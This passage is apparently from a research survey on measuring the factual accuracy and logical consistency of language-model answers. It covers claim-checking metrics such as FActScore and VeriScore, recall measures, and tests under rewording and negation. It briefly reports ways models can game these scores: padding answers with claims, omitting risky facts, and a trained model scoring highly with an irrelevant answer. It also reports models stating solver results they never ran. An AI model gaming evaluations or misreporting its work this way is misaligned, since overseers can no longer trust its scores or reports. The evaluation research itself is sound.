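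Splitting a sentence into claims is hard because the claims must meet several requirements, which Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) list in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. Each claim must follow from the original sentence, be checkable and make sense on its own. Together, the claims must cover everything checkable in the sentence. They must also be of a size that the checking model handles well.

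The size of the claims affects accuracy a good deal. Magomere and colleagues used the same Llama model to split single sentences from biographies written by ChatGPT, and got about 11 claims per sentence with FActScore's instructions and about 3 with those of VeriScore, a later method. The final verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 73% with the finer claims and 82% with the coarser ones. The test counted a sentence as supported only if every claim from it passed, so each extra claim added a chance of rejecting a true sentence. For example, if a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a true sentence passes 86% of the time when split into 3 claims but only 57% of the time when split into 11.

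A claim also loses meaning out of context. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and a search engine can't determine who "his" refers to. Other statements depend on a connection between their parts. One model wrote that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting this into one claim about Johnson and another about impeachment would lose the precedent, which is the part that needs checking. Magomere and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the sentence to name relations such as cause or comparison before splitting it.

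### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, which consist mostly of specific, checkable statements. They took 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Human annotators corrected a language model's list of atomic facts, and others checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies. The score rests on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself.

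InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%. Facts unrelated to the person count as errors in these scores. The published share of each label shows this, although the paper describes annotators setting such facts aside without checking them. Excluding these facts would raise the scores to about 49%, 65% and 85%. Perplexity would gain the most because it often copied irrelevant search results.

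FActScore excludes biographies that a model declines to write, and it doesn't penalise short ones. A model can therefore raise its score by writing only about easy subjects or by including only the safest claims.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, added steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones, and used a score that also rewards the number of supported claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that SAFE still treats almost everything in a text as a claim. For example, it extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and produced four overlapping claims from a single statement about Longwood House, starting with "Longwood House is a place". They also found that the relevance step removed claims worth checking.

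VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. It extracts no claims from opinions, advice or fiction. It reads each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after. This context lets it replace a word like "his" with a name while extracting the claim, so it needs no separate rewriting step.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
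|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Every atomic fact | Every atomic fact, rewritten and filtered for relevance | Verifiable claims only, extracted in context |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google Search, with repeated queries | Google Search, one query per claim |
| Score | Precision | Precision and number of supported claims | Precision and number of supported claims |

### Support is not the same as truth

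A claim checker tests whether a source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose this test because sources can conflict and users trust different ones. But the checker will reject a true claim that is missing from the source and accept a false one if the source contains the same error.

Both kinds of gap appear in a sample of 30 facts from Perplexity that annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were claims that would probably appear in Wikipedia if they were true, such as the actor Kang Ji-hwan's donations to charity. Their absence is a reason to doubt them but doesn't prove them false. Wikipedia was inconsistent in one other case, and the annotators had made a mistake in three. Thirteen of the 30 facts directly conflicted with a sentence in Wikipedia.

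When claims are checked against web search results, missing evidence is a larger problem than contradictory evidence. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using up to ten search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and left 42% undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "unsupported". A low VeriScore precision may therefore mean that a model wrote many falsehoods, or that it wrote about things a quick search doesn't find.

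The distinction also matters when a user asks for an answer based on a document they supply. An answer that follows the document is correct for the task even if the document is out of date, but a checker that used the open web would mark it wrong.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Let T be the number of claims extracted from an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. SAFE and VeriScore combine them as follows:

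- precision: P = S / T
- recall: R = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

(The formula for S printed in *VERISCORE* also divides by the number of claims, although the text describes S as a count.)

Suppose an answer has 15 claims and the evidence supports 12 of them. The score then depends on K:

| K | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

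The answer is the same in both rows. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims across all tested models' answers to one type of question, so an answer's score depends on how many claims the other models made. It also uses the same K for a question that needs three facts and one that needs thirty.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to F1@K = 2S / (T + K), which is the formula for token F1 with K in place of the reference length. Adding a claim with probability p of being supported raises the expected score whenever p is more than half the current score. For the answer above with K = 20, that means any p above 0.34, so a model can gain by adding claims that are more likely to be wrong than right. Once S reaches K, only precision affects the score.

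Recall in this formula counts true statements, whether or not they are relevant. If the answer is about penicillin and the model adds five true statements about the streets around St Mary's Hospital, S rises to 17 and T to 20, so the score rises from 0.69 to 0.85. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls R "helpfulness", but an answer can reach the maximum R without containing anything the user asked for.

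### How much the scores depend on the procedure

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods whose inventors had reported gains in factual accuracy. They applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored its long answers with VeriScore. Apart from one small gain and one artefact, no method significantly beat the original model. Scoring details affected the results more than the choice of training method did.

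#### Irrelevant claims

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even if it doesn't address the question. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims. This lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general questions for every version of the tested model that gave long answers. Between 178 and 223 of each version's 490 biographies contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

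One of the training methods, FactGRPO, rewarded the model for supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the trained model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward.

#### Unstable claim lists and empty answers

Two scoring runs on the same responses extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore come from the extraction step.

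Precision is also hard to interpret when answers are very short. FAITH, another of the five methods, taught the model to answer in a few words. It had the highest precision on biographies, 0.37, but its answers averaged only 0.4 supported claims, and its F1@K was about 0.04. On general questions, most of its answers contained no claims. Amatya and colleagues counted these as having a precision of 0, which made the average 0.10. Leaving them out would have raised it to 0.78.

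#### The choice of K

Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with K set to the median of different groups of models, which ranged from 5 to 29. The original model's F1@K fell from 0.44 to 0.33 as K rose. At K = 20, FactGRPO had a statistically significant advantage of 0.017 once irrelevant claims were removed, but adding one more trained model to the group raised the median to 23, and the advantage was no longer significant.

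#### The source of evidence

If the search finds no support for a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one. To see how much this matters, Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies again, using each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking of the models also changed. FactGRPO and a method called FLAME scored slightly below the original model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia.

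### Agreement with human labels

Comparisons of FActScore with human annotation have mainly looked at overall scores for whole systems. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which system had written the biography. An automatic version, which looks up Wikipedia passages and has a language model label the facts, estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. This supports using it to compare systems, but doesn't show that the individual labels are right, because errors can cancel out in an average.

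Song and colleagues tested VeriScore's extraction step by asking three raters to choose between its claims and SAFE's. The raters preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements (93%). But they were told to prefer the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce, and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money. In a separate test of labelling, three people all agreed on 82% of 50 claims (Fleiss' kappa was 0.73). This shows that people can label claims consistently, but it doesn't measure how well the program does so.

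In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled (kappa 0.50). On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore's label matched theirs 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). People agreed with 97% of VeriScore's decisions to accept a claim but only 65% of its decisions to reject one, so its precision is more likely to be too low than too high. The relevance filter was also too strict. People agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the 4 to 15 points lost to irrelevant claims are an upper limit.

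#### Checking whole sentences

A checker could avoid some splitting errors by splitting sentences only when necessary. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and has a language model list the connections it makes between people, places and other things. These connections form a graph. If the graph is compact and in one piece, the program checks the sentence as a unit. Otherwise, it checks each connection, rewrites the unresolved ones as new claims and searches again.

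The test used sentences from model answers that people had labelled claim by claim. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, it compared the method with VeriScore and with FastFact, a cheaper checker that relies more on the model's own knowledge. The accuracies below are balanced, so guessing would give 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three. They cover the 2,468 sentences for which all three methods returned a verdict.

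| Method | Units checked per answer | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| FastFact | 17.3 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

ElementCheck matched VeriScore on the two-way decision while checking about half as many units, and it was better at telling false claims from undecided ones. SAFE, which was tested on a somewhat different set of sentences, extracted 94 claims per answer and had a balanced accuracy of only 0.54. The scoring penalized methods that split text into many small claims, because a single contradicted claim made the whole sentence count as contradicted.

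The second search accounted for most of the improvement. In a version that didn't use the graph, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.70 and the share of unsupported sentences that the program caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the number of results in the first search brought no improvement.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Precision can't detect omissions, and F1@K can show that an answer has few supported claims but not which facts are missing. Measuring factual recall properly requires a list of the facts a complete answer should contain.

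#### Importance-weighted recall

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such a list automatically. Their program retrieves documents for the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's weight:

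weighted recall = total weight of the facts the answer covers / total weight of all the facts

Here is how it might work for "Who discovered penicillin, and when?", with invented ratings:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming discovered penicillin | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The discovery was in 1928 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Fleming worked at St Mary's Hospital | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Florey and Chain shared his Nobel Prize | 1 | 3 | 0.50 |

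An answer that gives only Fleming's name and the year covers two of the four facts, so its unweighted recall is 0.50. Its weighted recall is 3.75 / 4.75, or 0.79, which better reflects that it answered the question.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall, but this holds for only two of their three datasets. On the third, LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 43% recall and 39% precision.

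The absolute figures also warrant caution. Biographies by Llama 3.1 8B had a precision of 8% in this study, compared with 35% in the study by Amatya and colleagues. This is probably because Jafari and colleagues retrieved documents once per question and checked every claim against them, whereas VeriScore runs a new search for each claim. Jafari and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for the facts, ratings or coverage verdicts.

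#### GAMUT

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a Meta benchmark of 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to make it. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Pro researched and drafted a list of what a complete answer should contain, and human annotators checked and revised it.

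Grading answers against a fixed list of required facts would often be unfair. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. For such questions, GAMUT uses a check like "mention at least two of the following", plus less important checks for further items. It adds a separate check for the order of steps when the order matters. A question has about 15 checks on average, each assigned to one of three levels of importance.

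A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If the numbers of these verdicts within one level are M, H, N and C, the score for that level is:

score = (M + 0.5H − 2C) / (M + H + N + 2C)

The total score weights the three levels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose an answer meets 6 of 10 checks, partly meets 1 and misses 3. It scores 6.5/10, or 0.65. If it contradicts one of the missed checks instead of leaving it out, the score falls to 4.5/11, or 0.41. A model can therefore score higher by leaving out a fact it is likely to get wrong.

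Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows some of the results, in per cent. In the last column, the question names the object, so the model doesn't have to recognise it in a photograph.

| Model | GAMUT score | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Score without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
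| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 50.7 | 11.5 | 23.4 |

All 14 models missed far more checks than they contradicted. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks but missed more than Gemini did. A precision score would hide or reverse this difference because it ignores omissions. GAMUT has the opposite weakness, since it does not penalize invented details that no check covers.

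When Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers instead of Gemini, the ranking stayed the same and no score moved by more than 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher, but only a few closely ranked models changed places. Agreement between these judges can't reveal errors that all three share. It also can't rule out an advantage for Gemini models from the drafting stage, where Gemini may have listed the facts that Gemini models tend to mention.

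### Checking research reports

Some AI systems now search the literature and write long reports on specialist questions. These reports are much harder to check than biographies because the evidence for a sentence may be spread over several papers, and even a claim that matches its citation may be wrong if the cited paper is outdated or disputed. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares claims with the wider literature, not only with the sources the report cites.

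Huang and colleagues first tested whether experts could provide reliable labels. PhD-level researchers checked reports on questions from their own fields. The reports included 143 sentences with known answers, 120 of which Huang and colleagues had altered to introduce an error. The experts judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, whereas rejecting every sentence would have scored 84%. The low figure mostly reflects how easily readers miss plausible errors, and is less informative about their accuracy on ordinary sentences.

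The experts were much more accurate when they reviewed evidence against existing labels. In a procedure called Audit-then-Score, an AI agent checks the same claims and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with the current label. The expert then decides whether the label or the agent's verdict is better supported. Accuracy on the known sentences rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly strong agents. In the first round, a correct agent led experts to fix a wrong verdict in 22% of cases, while a mistaken agent led them to abandon a correct one in 3%.

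The resulting labels form a benchmark for automatic checkers. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and asks follow-up questions about them. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches its budget. All the checkers in the table use GPT-4.1. Precision and recall refer to the sentences each checker accepted as supported.

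| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% |

About 59% of the test sentences are supported, so marking every sentence as supported would have been more accurate than using VeriScore or SAFE. Both rejected most of the true sentences, probably because short search snippets rarely contain the evidence for a technical claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, accepted almost all sentences.

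DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat inflated, because versions of it supplied the arguments in two of the three audit rounds and so helped shape the labels. Its results on two older datasets are more independent. It matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, which covers general answers by language models. Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements and estimated its true accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. They didn't re-examine the cases where DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed, so their review could raise the scores but not lower them, and cases where both were wrong still count as correct.

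DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, and a research report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy drops to 76.3%.

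## How can the logical consistency of answers be measured?

A claim checker tests each statement separately, so it can miss a conflict between two of them. Suppose a model says a company was "founded in 1998" and "marked its twentieth anniversary in 2015". A company founded in 1998 turns twenty in 2018, so at least one statement is wrong. If the search finds nothing about the company, the checker labels both statements undecided, as it would if they were consistent. Comparing the answer with a reference that is just "1998" doesn't reveal the conflict either, because the second statement lowers ROUGE-L F1 by the same amount whether it gives 2015 or 2018.

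Agreement among the statements of one answer is one of four kinds of consistency:

| Kind | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Within an answer | All the statements can be true together | "Founded in 1998" and "marked its twentieth anniversary in 2015" |
| Under rewording | The same question in other words gets an equivalent answer | "Fleming" for "Who discovered penicillin?" but "Florey" for "Whose discovery was penicillin?" |
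| Under negation | The model accepts either a claim or its negation, not both | "Yes" to both "Is it true that Fleming discovered penicillin?" and "Is it false that Fleming discovered penicillin?" |
| From premises to conclusion | If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true | "Fleming worked in London. The discoverer of penicillin worked in London. So Fleming discovered penicillin." |

Checking consistency under rewording and negation requires comparing at least two answers, but similarity metrics and claim checkers score one answer at a time. Both methods can also miss invalid reasoning within a single answer, as in the argument about Fleming. All three of its sentences are true, so its factual precision is 1, and its conclusion could match a reference word for word. But the same reasoning would credit anyone else who worked in London with the discovery. Checking claims separately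 also overlooks the order of events. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer can get every milestone in an object's history right but put them in the wrong order.

### Conflicts between two statements

Some apparent conflicts are harmless, so graders need a strict definition of contradiction. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two statements as contradictory only if they cannot both be true and they concern the same thing at the same time, under the same conditions and measured the same way. The answer must also assert both statements, without withdrawing one or offering it as an alternative. There is no contradiction, for example, if the company's 2015 party marked twenty years since its founders met.

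The simplest test uses an entailment model or a language-model judge to check every pair of statements for conflicts. An answer with n statements has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 435 for 30 statements and 4,950 for 100. False alarms increase in proportion to the number of pairs. If the judge wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of compatible pairs, a consistent answer with 30 statements will get about four false alarms.

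Comparing only statements that resemble each other reduces the number of comparisons needed. *CaseFacts* (2026) looked for contradictions between claims from different court cases by grouping pairs of claims by embedding similarity and having a judge check a sample from each group. The large majority of the contradictions were among the most similar pairs. Embeddings tend to place a sentence close to its negation, which helps when choosing pairs to check for contradictions but is a flaw when similarity is used to grade answers.

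Averaging the results for all pairs into one score hides rare contradictions. *WSI-Agents* (2025), a system that answers questions about microscope slides, rates the compatibility of each pair from 0 to 1 and takes the mean. Thirty statements form 435 pairs, so if one pair scores 0 and the rest score 1, the mean is 434/435, or 0.998. Counting the contradictions would be more informative.

### Conflicts that no pair reveals

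Suppose an answer contains these three statements:

- A is older than B.
- B is older than C.
- C is older than A.

The statements "A is older than B," "B is older than C," and "C is older than A" cannot all be true, because A would have to be older than itself. But any two of them are compatible, so an entailment model that tests the three pairs correctly finds no contradiction, and the average compatibility is a perfect 1.

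Testing groups of three would catch this case but would miss some others. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes a kind of conflict that can involve any number of statements. For example, ten people sit in a circle after a yes-or-no vote, and an answer states for each pair of neighbours whether they voted the same way or opposite ways. Going round the circle has to lead back to the first person's vote, so the number of "opposite" statements must be even. If it is odd, the ten statements cannot all be true, even though any nine of them are consistent. Testing every group is impractical, because 30 statements form more than a billion groups.

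For statements about order, there is a much faster method. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models about the order in time of every pair among 20 items. Their program draws each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. A loop of arrows means that the answers contradict each other. The program then looks for an order that fits as many arrows as possible and counts those that point backwards:

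inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of items. The statements about A, B and C give three arrows, one of which must point backwards, so their inconsistency is 1/3. Finding the fewest backward arrows takes too long for large sets, so the program approximates this number and may overstate the inconsistency.

On three sets of items, inconsistency ranged from 1% to 14% for GPT-4o and from 56% to 84% for a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Scores this high are possible because the researchers asked about each pair in both directions, so a model that always replied "before" would be 100% inconsistent. These models are old now, but the method works for any model.

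Most statements aren't about order, so He and colleagues used a language model to judge whole sets of claims. They planted contradictions in sets of about 30 claims and asked the model to return the largest consistent subset. On sets from VitaminC, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed nearly all the contradictions but kept only 62% of the valid claims.

Their alternative asks the model only whether a given group of claims is consistent. The program repeatedly splits the set to find a smallest conflicting group, meaning one that becomes consistent if any one claim is removed. It then deletes enough claims to break up every such group it has found. Sonnet 4.5 kept 96% of the valid claims with this method, but Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with the direct request on sets from FEVER. Each planted conflict in VitaminC was between just two claims, so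 those results don't show whether the method finds conflicts like the one among A, B and C.

### Translation into formal logic

A theorem prover or constraint solver can test a whole set of statements exactly, but it needs them in a formal language. For the company, the translation is short:

- founded = 1998
- anniversary = founded + 20
- anniversary = 2015

No values satisfy all three lines, so the solver reports a contradiction. The statements about age need two extra rules:

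- older(A, B), older(B, C), older(C, A)
- for all x, y and z: if older(x, y) and older(y, z), then older(x, z)
- for all x: not older(x, x)

Only the first line comes from the answer. The two rules come from the meaning of "older", and without them the solver would treat "older" as an arbitrary relation and find no contradiction. Similarly, the company's description doesn't state that a twentieth anniversary comes twenty years after the founding.

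The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes solvers as reliable and explainable when they have precise input. A language model usually has to produce that input, and it can make errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists missing negations, "some" in place of "all", invented statements and swapped arguments among these errors. If the model writes older(A, C) instead of older(C, A), the contradiction disappears and the solver passes the answer. Other errors create contradictions that were not in the answer.

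*Know Your Limits* (2026) found such problems when models translated legal text for a solver. Even the best model, Claude, made errors in about 25.5% of its programs. Some models also reported a solver result without running the code, and the solver gave a different result when the researchers ran it. A testing program should therefore run the solver itself. Still, the solver correctly classified some cases that the models got wrong by their own reasoning.

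### Contradictions in long reports

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) scored research reports by nine AI systems on 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 counted the factual and logical contradictions within each report, and a formula turned the count into a score from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 separately checked whether the cited sources supported the report's statements. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Internal consistency | Support from cited sources |
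|---|---|---|
| Manus-1.6 | 92.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 15.0 |
| TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 | 80.2 | 68.6 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.2 | 51.2 |

Gemini's reports rarely contradicted themselves, but their citations supported few of their statements. Across all nine systems, the correlation between the scores for consistency and citation support is −0.60. With so few systems, that could be chance, but it gives no reason to check internal consistency instead of sources. Counting contradictions also favours short or vague reports, which have fewer statements that could conflict.

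People also find these contradictions hard to judge. In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators compared pairs of reports on eight aspects of their logic, with detailed instructions for each pair. They agreed least on internal consistency, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.68 to 0.78 on the other seven aspects. One likely reason is that conflicting statements can be pages apart. Human ratings are therefore a less reliable standard for checking a judge's consistency scores on long reports than for checking its scores on other qualities.

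### Consistency under rewording

Elazar and colleagues showed in 2021 that rewording a prompt could change the answers that language models of the time gave. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 later models, up to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematics problems.

The hardest part of such a test is making sure the new wording asks the same question. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They kept a pair only if a language-model judge confirmed that both versions asked for the same information and an entailment model found that each implied the other. People checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The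 models being tested answered without random sampling, so differences between their answers came from the wording.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
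| Qwen3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1% | 0.9% | 47.2% |

Accuracy barely changes because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If ten of a hundred answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, accuracy is the same but a fifth of the grades have changed. Faghih and colleagues therefore also count the questions a model gets right in every wording and those it gets right in at least one. They treat the second count as a sign of what the model knows, although some of those answers may be lucky guesses.

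In the last column, answers to factual questions are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The small Qwen model almost never answered correctly, so most of its conflicts must be between a wrong answer and a refusal. A model that named a different wrong person each time would count as perfectly consistent, because every answer would get the same grade. To measure whether the answers agree, a program has to compare them with one another. Faghih and colleagues did this for mathematics by counting different wrong numbers as different answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counts distinct answers and reports at least two for 15% to 30% of questions.

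### Consistency under negation

If a claim is true, its negation is false, so a consistent model should accept exactly one of them. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a case in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and again when asked whether it is not one.

A test can ask whether each claim is true and whether its negation is true, then report the share of pairs that get opposite answers. This share reflects consistency, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the questions right, but its consistency is 0. Random guessing would average 50% on both.

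*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that some negated questions, such as those beginning "Is it not correct that...?", can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. It uses matched openings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" to reduce this effect.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested open questions instead. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, producing 105,048 examples such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", where any city except Madrid is a correct answer. They then measured how often a model's answer changed, counting only questions it had answered correctly in their original form.

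| Model | Answer changed | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 71.1% |

The open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, even though confidence that Madrid is the capital should make "Madrid" easier to avoid. The test doesn't show that these models would accept both a claim and its negation. People also rarely ask such negated questions, and a model might treat "not" as a mistake.

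### Whether a conclusion follows

A conclusion follows from its premises if it must be true whenever the premises are all true. An entailment model can test this by comparing the conclusion with all the premises combined into one text. The model may label an argument about Fleming as valid only because its conclusion is a familiar fact. Replacing the names with invented ones removes that clue.

A theorem prover doesn't rely on familiarity, but its proofs can be misleading when the premises are contradictory. In standard logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover could prove anything from an answer that contains one. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) tests for this by replacing the conclusion with "False". If the prover can still complete the proof, the premises contradict each other.

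Longer arguments need a check at every step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of graded mathematical proofs, marks a step as wrong if it makes an unfounded leap, applies a theorem whose conditions don't hold, or relies on an earlier wrong step. Adding 5 to 3 correctly still counts as an error if the 3 was wrong. For research reports, *Super Research* (2026) measures the share of conclusions connected to stated facts by unbroken chains of citations, and multiplies that share by a measure of coverage.

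Language models judge such steps unevenly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models sometimes marked a step as an error and accepted the same kind of step elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues planted logical faults in reports and asked judges to compare the damaged versions with the originals. OpenAI's o3 chose the damaged version relatively often when the fault was a missing link between evidence and conclusion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3 filled in the missing reasoning itself.

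These checks matter because a correct answer can rest on an invalid argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to physics problems and found that 24 of the 154 with the right answer contained a false step. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples from mathematics. In one, the problem asks for the sum of two numbers, and an invalid method reaches the right total because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. In another, the model's equation gives −827, but the next line has the correct answer, 73.

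An answer can also reach the right verdict from a wrong date calculation. *Time as Structure* (2026) tested a program that works out whether claims reached a tribunal before the legal deadline. Of its 14 answers, 12 had the right verdict, but three of those 12 had the wrong number of days because the program had started counting from the wrong date. Those three verdicts were right only because the claims were early or late by a wide margin.

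An answer's conclusion can also contradict its own valid reasoning. In the same study, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions gave 21 answers about the deadlines. In six, the calculation showed that the claim was late, but the verdict was that it was in time. The answer format put the verdict first, so the models may have chosen it before doing the calculation.

### Consistency without truth

A model can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, for example if it dates the discovery of penicillin to 1938 however the question is worded and rejects the negation of that claim. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole, with an area of one square metre, without ever contradicting itself.

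*Time as Structure* tested this on seven real cases. The researchers asked models six questions about each, including the deadline, the date of the claim, the number of days late and the verdict. The answers have to satisfy simple rules, such as:

- days late = date of the claim − deadline
- the claim is in time if, and only if, days late ≤ 0

A program can apply these rules without knowing the correct answers. The table compares asking the six questions separately with asking them in one prompt. The totals vary because some answers were unreadable.

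| Model and method | Cases with contradictory answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Small Gemma model, separate questions | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Small Gemma model, one prompt | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

Asking everything in one prompt removed the contradictions but didn't improve the verdicts. Seven cases are too few to show that it made them worse. But Gemma's answers were consistent in all seven cases and gave the wrong verdict in five, so answers can agree with one another and still be wrong.

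An inconsistency is more informative, because it proves that at least one statement is false, even without evidence. True statements can't contradict one another, so deleting every false statement from an answer leaves a consistent set. The smallest number of deletions that restores consistency is therefore a lower limit on the number of false statements. That limit is one for the company's two dates and one for the ages of A, B and C, though neither test can identify which statement is false.

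## How are structured answers and task constraints checked?

When an answer is a number, a date, a list or a database query, a program can compare its content instead of its wording. The program first parses the text into typed data, such as a length in metres or a set of names, and then compares the data. The sea-level ranges "50–140 cm" and "0.5–1.4 m" look different as text, but after parsing they are the same pair of lengths.

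### Numbers and dates

To compare two quantities, a program converts them to the same unit and checks whether they differ by less than a tolerance. The tolerance can be a fixed amount, such as 0.05 degrees, or a share t of the reference:

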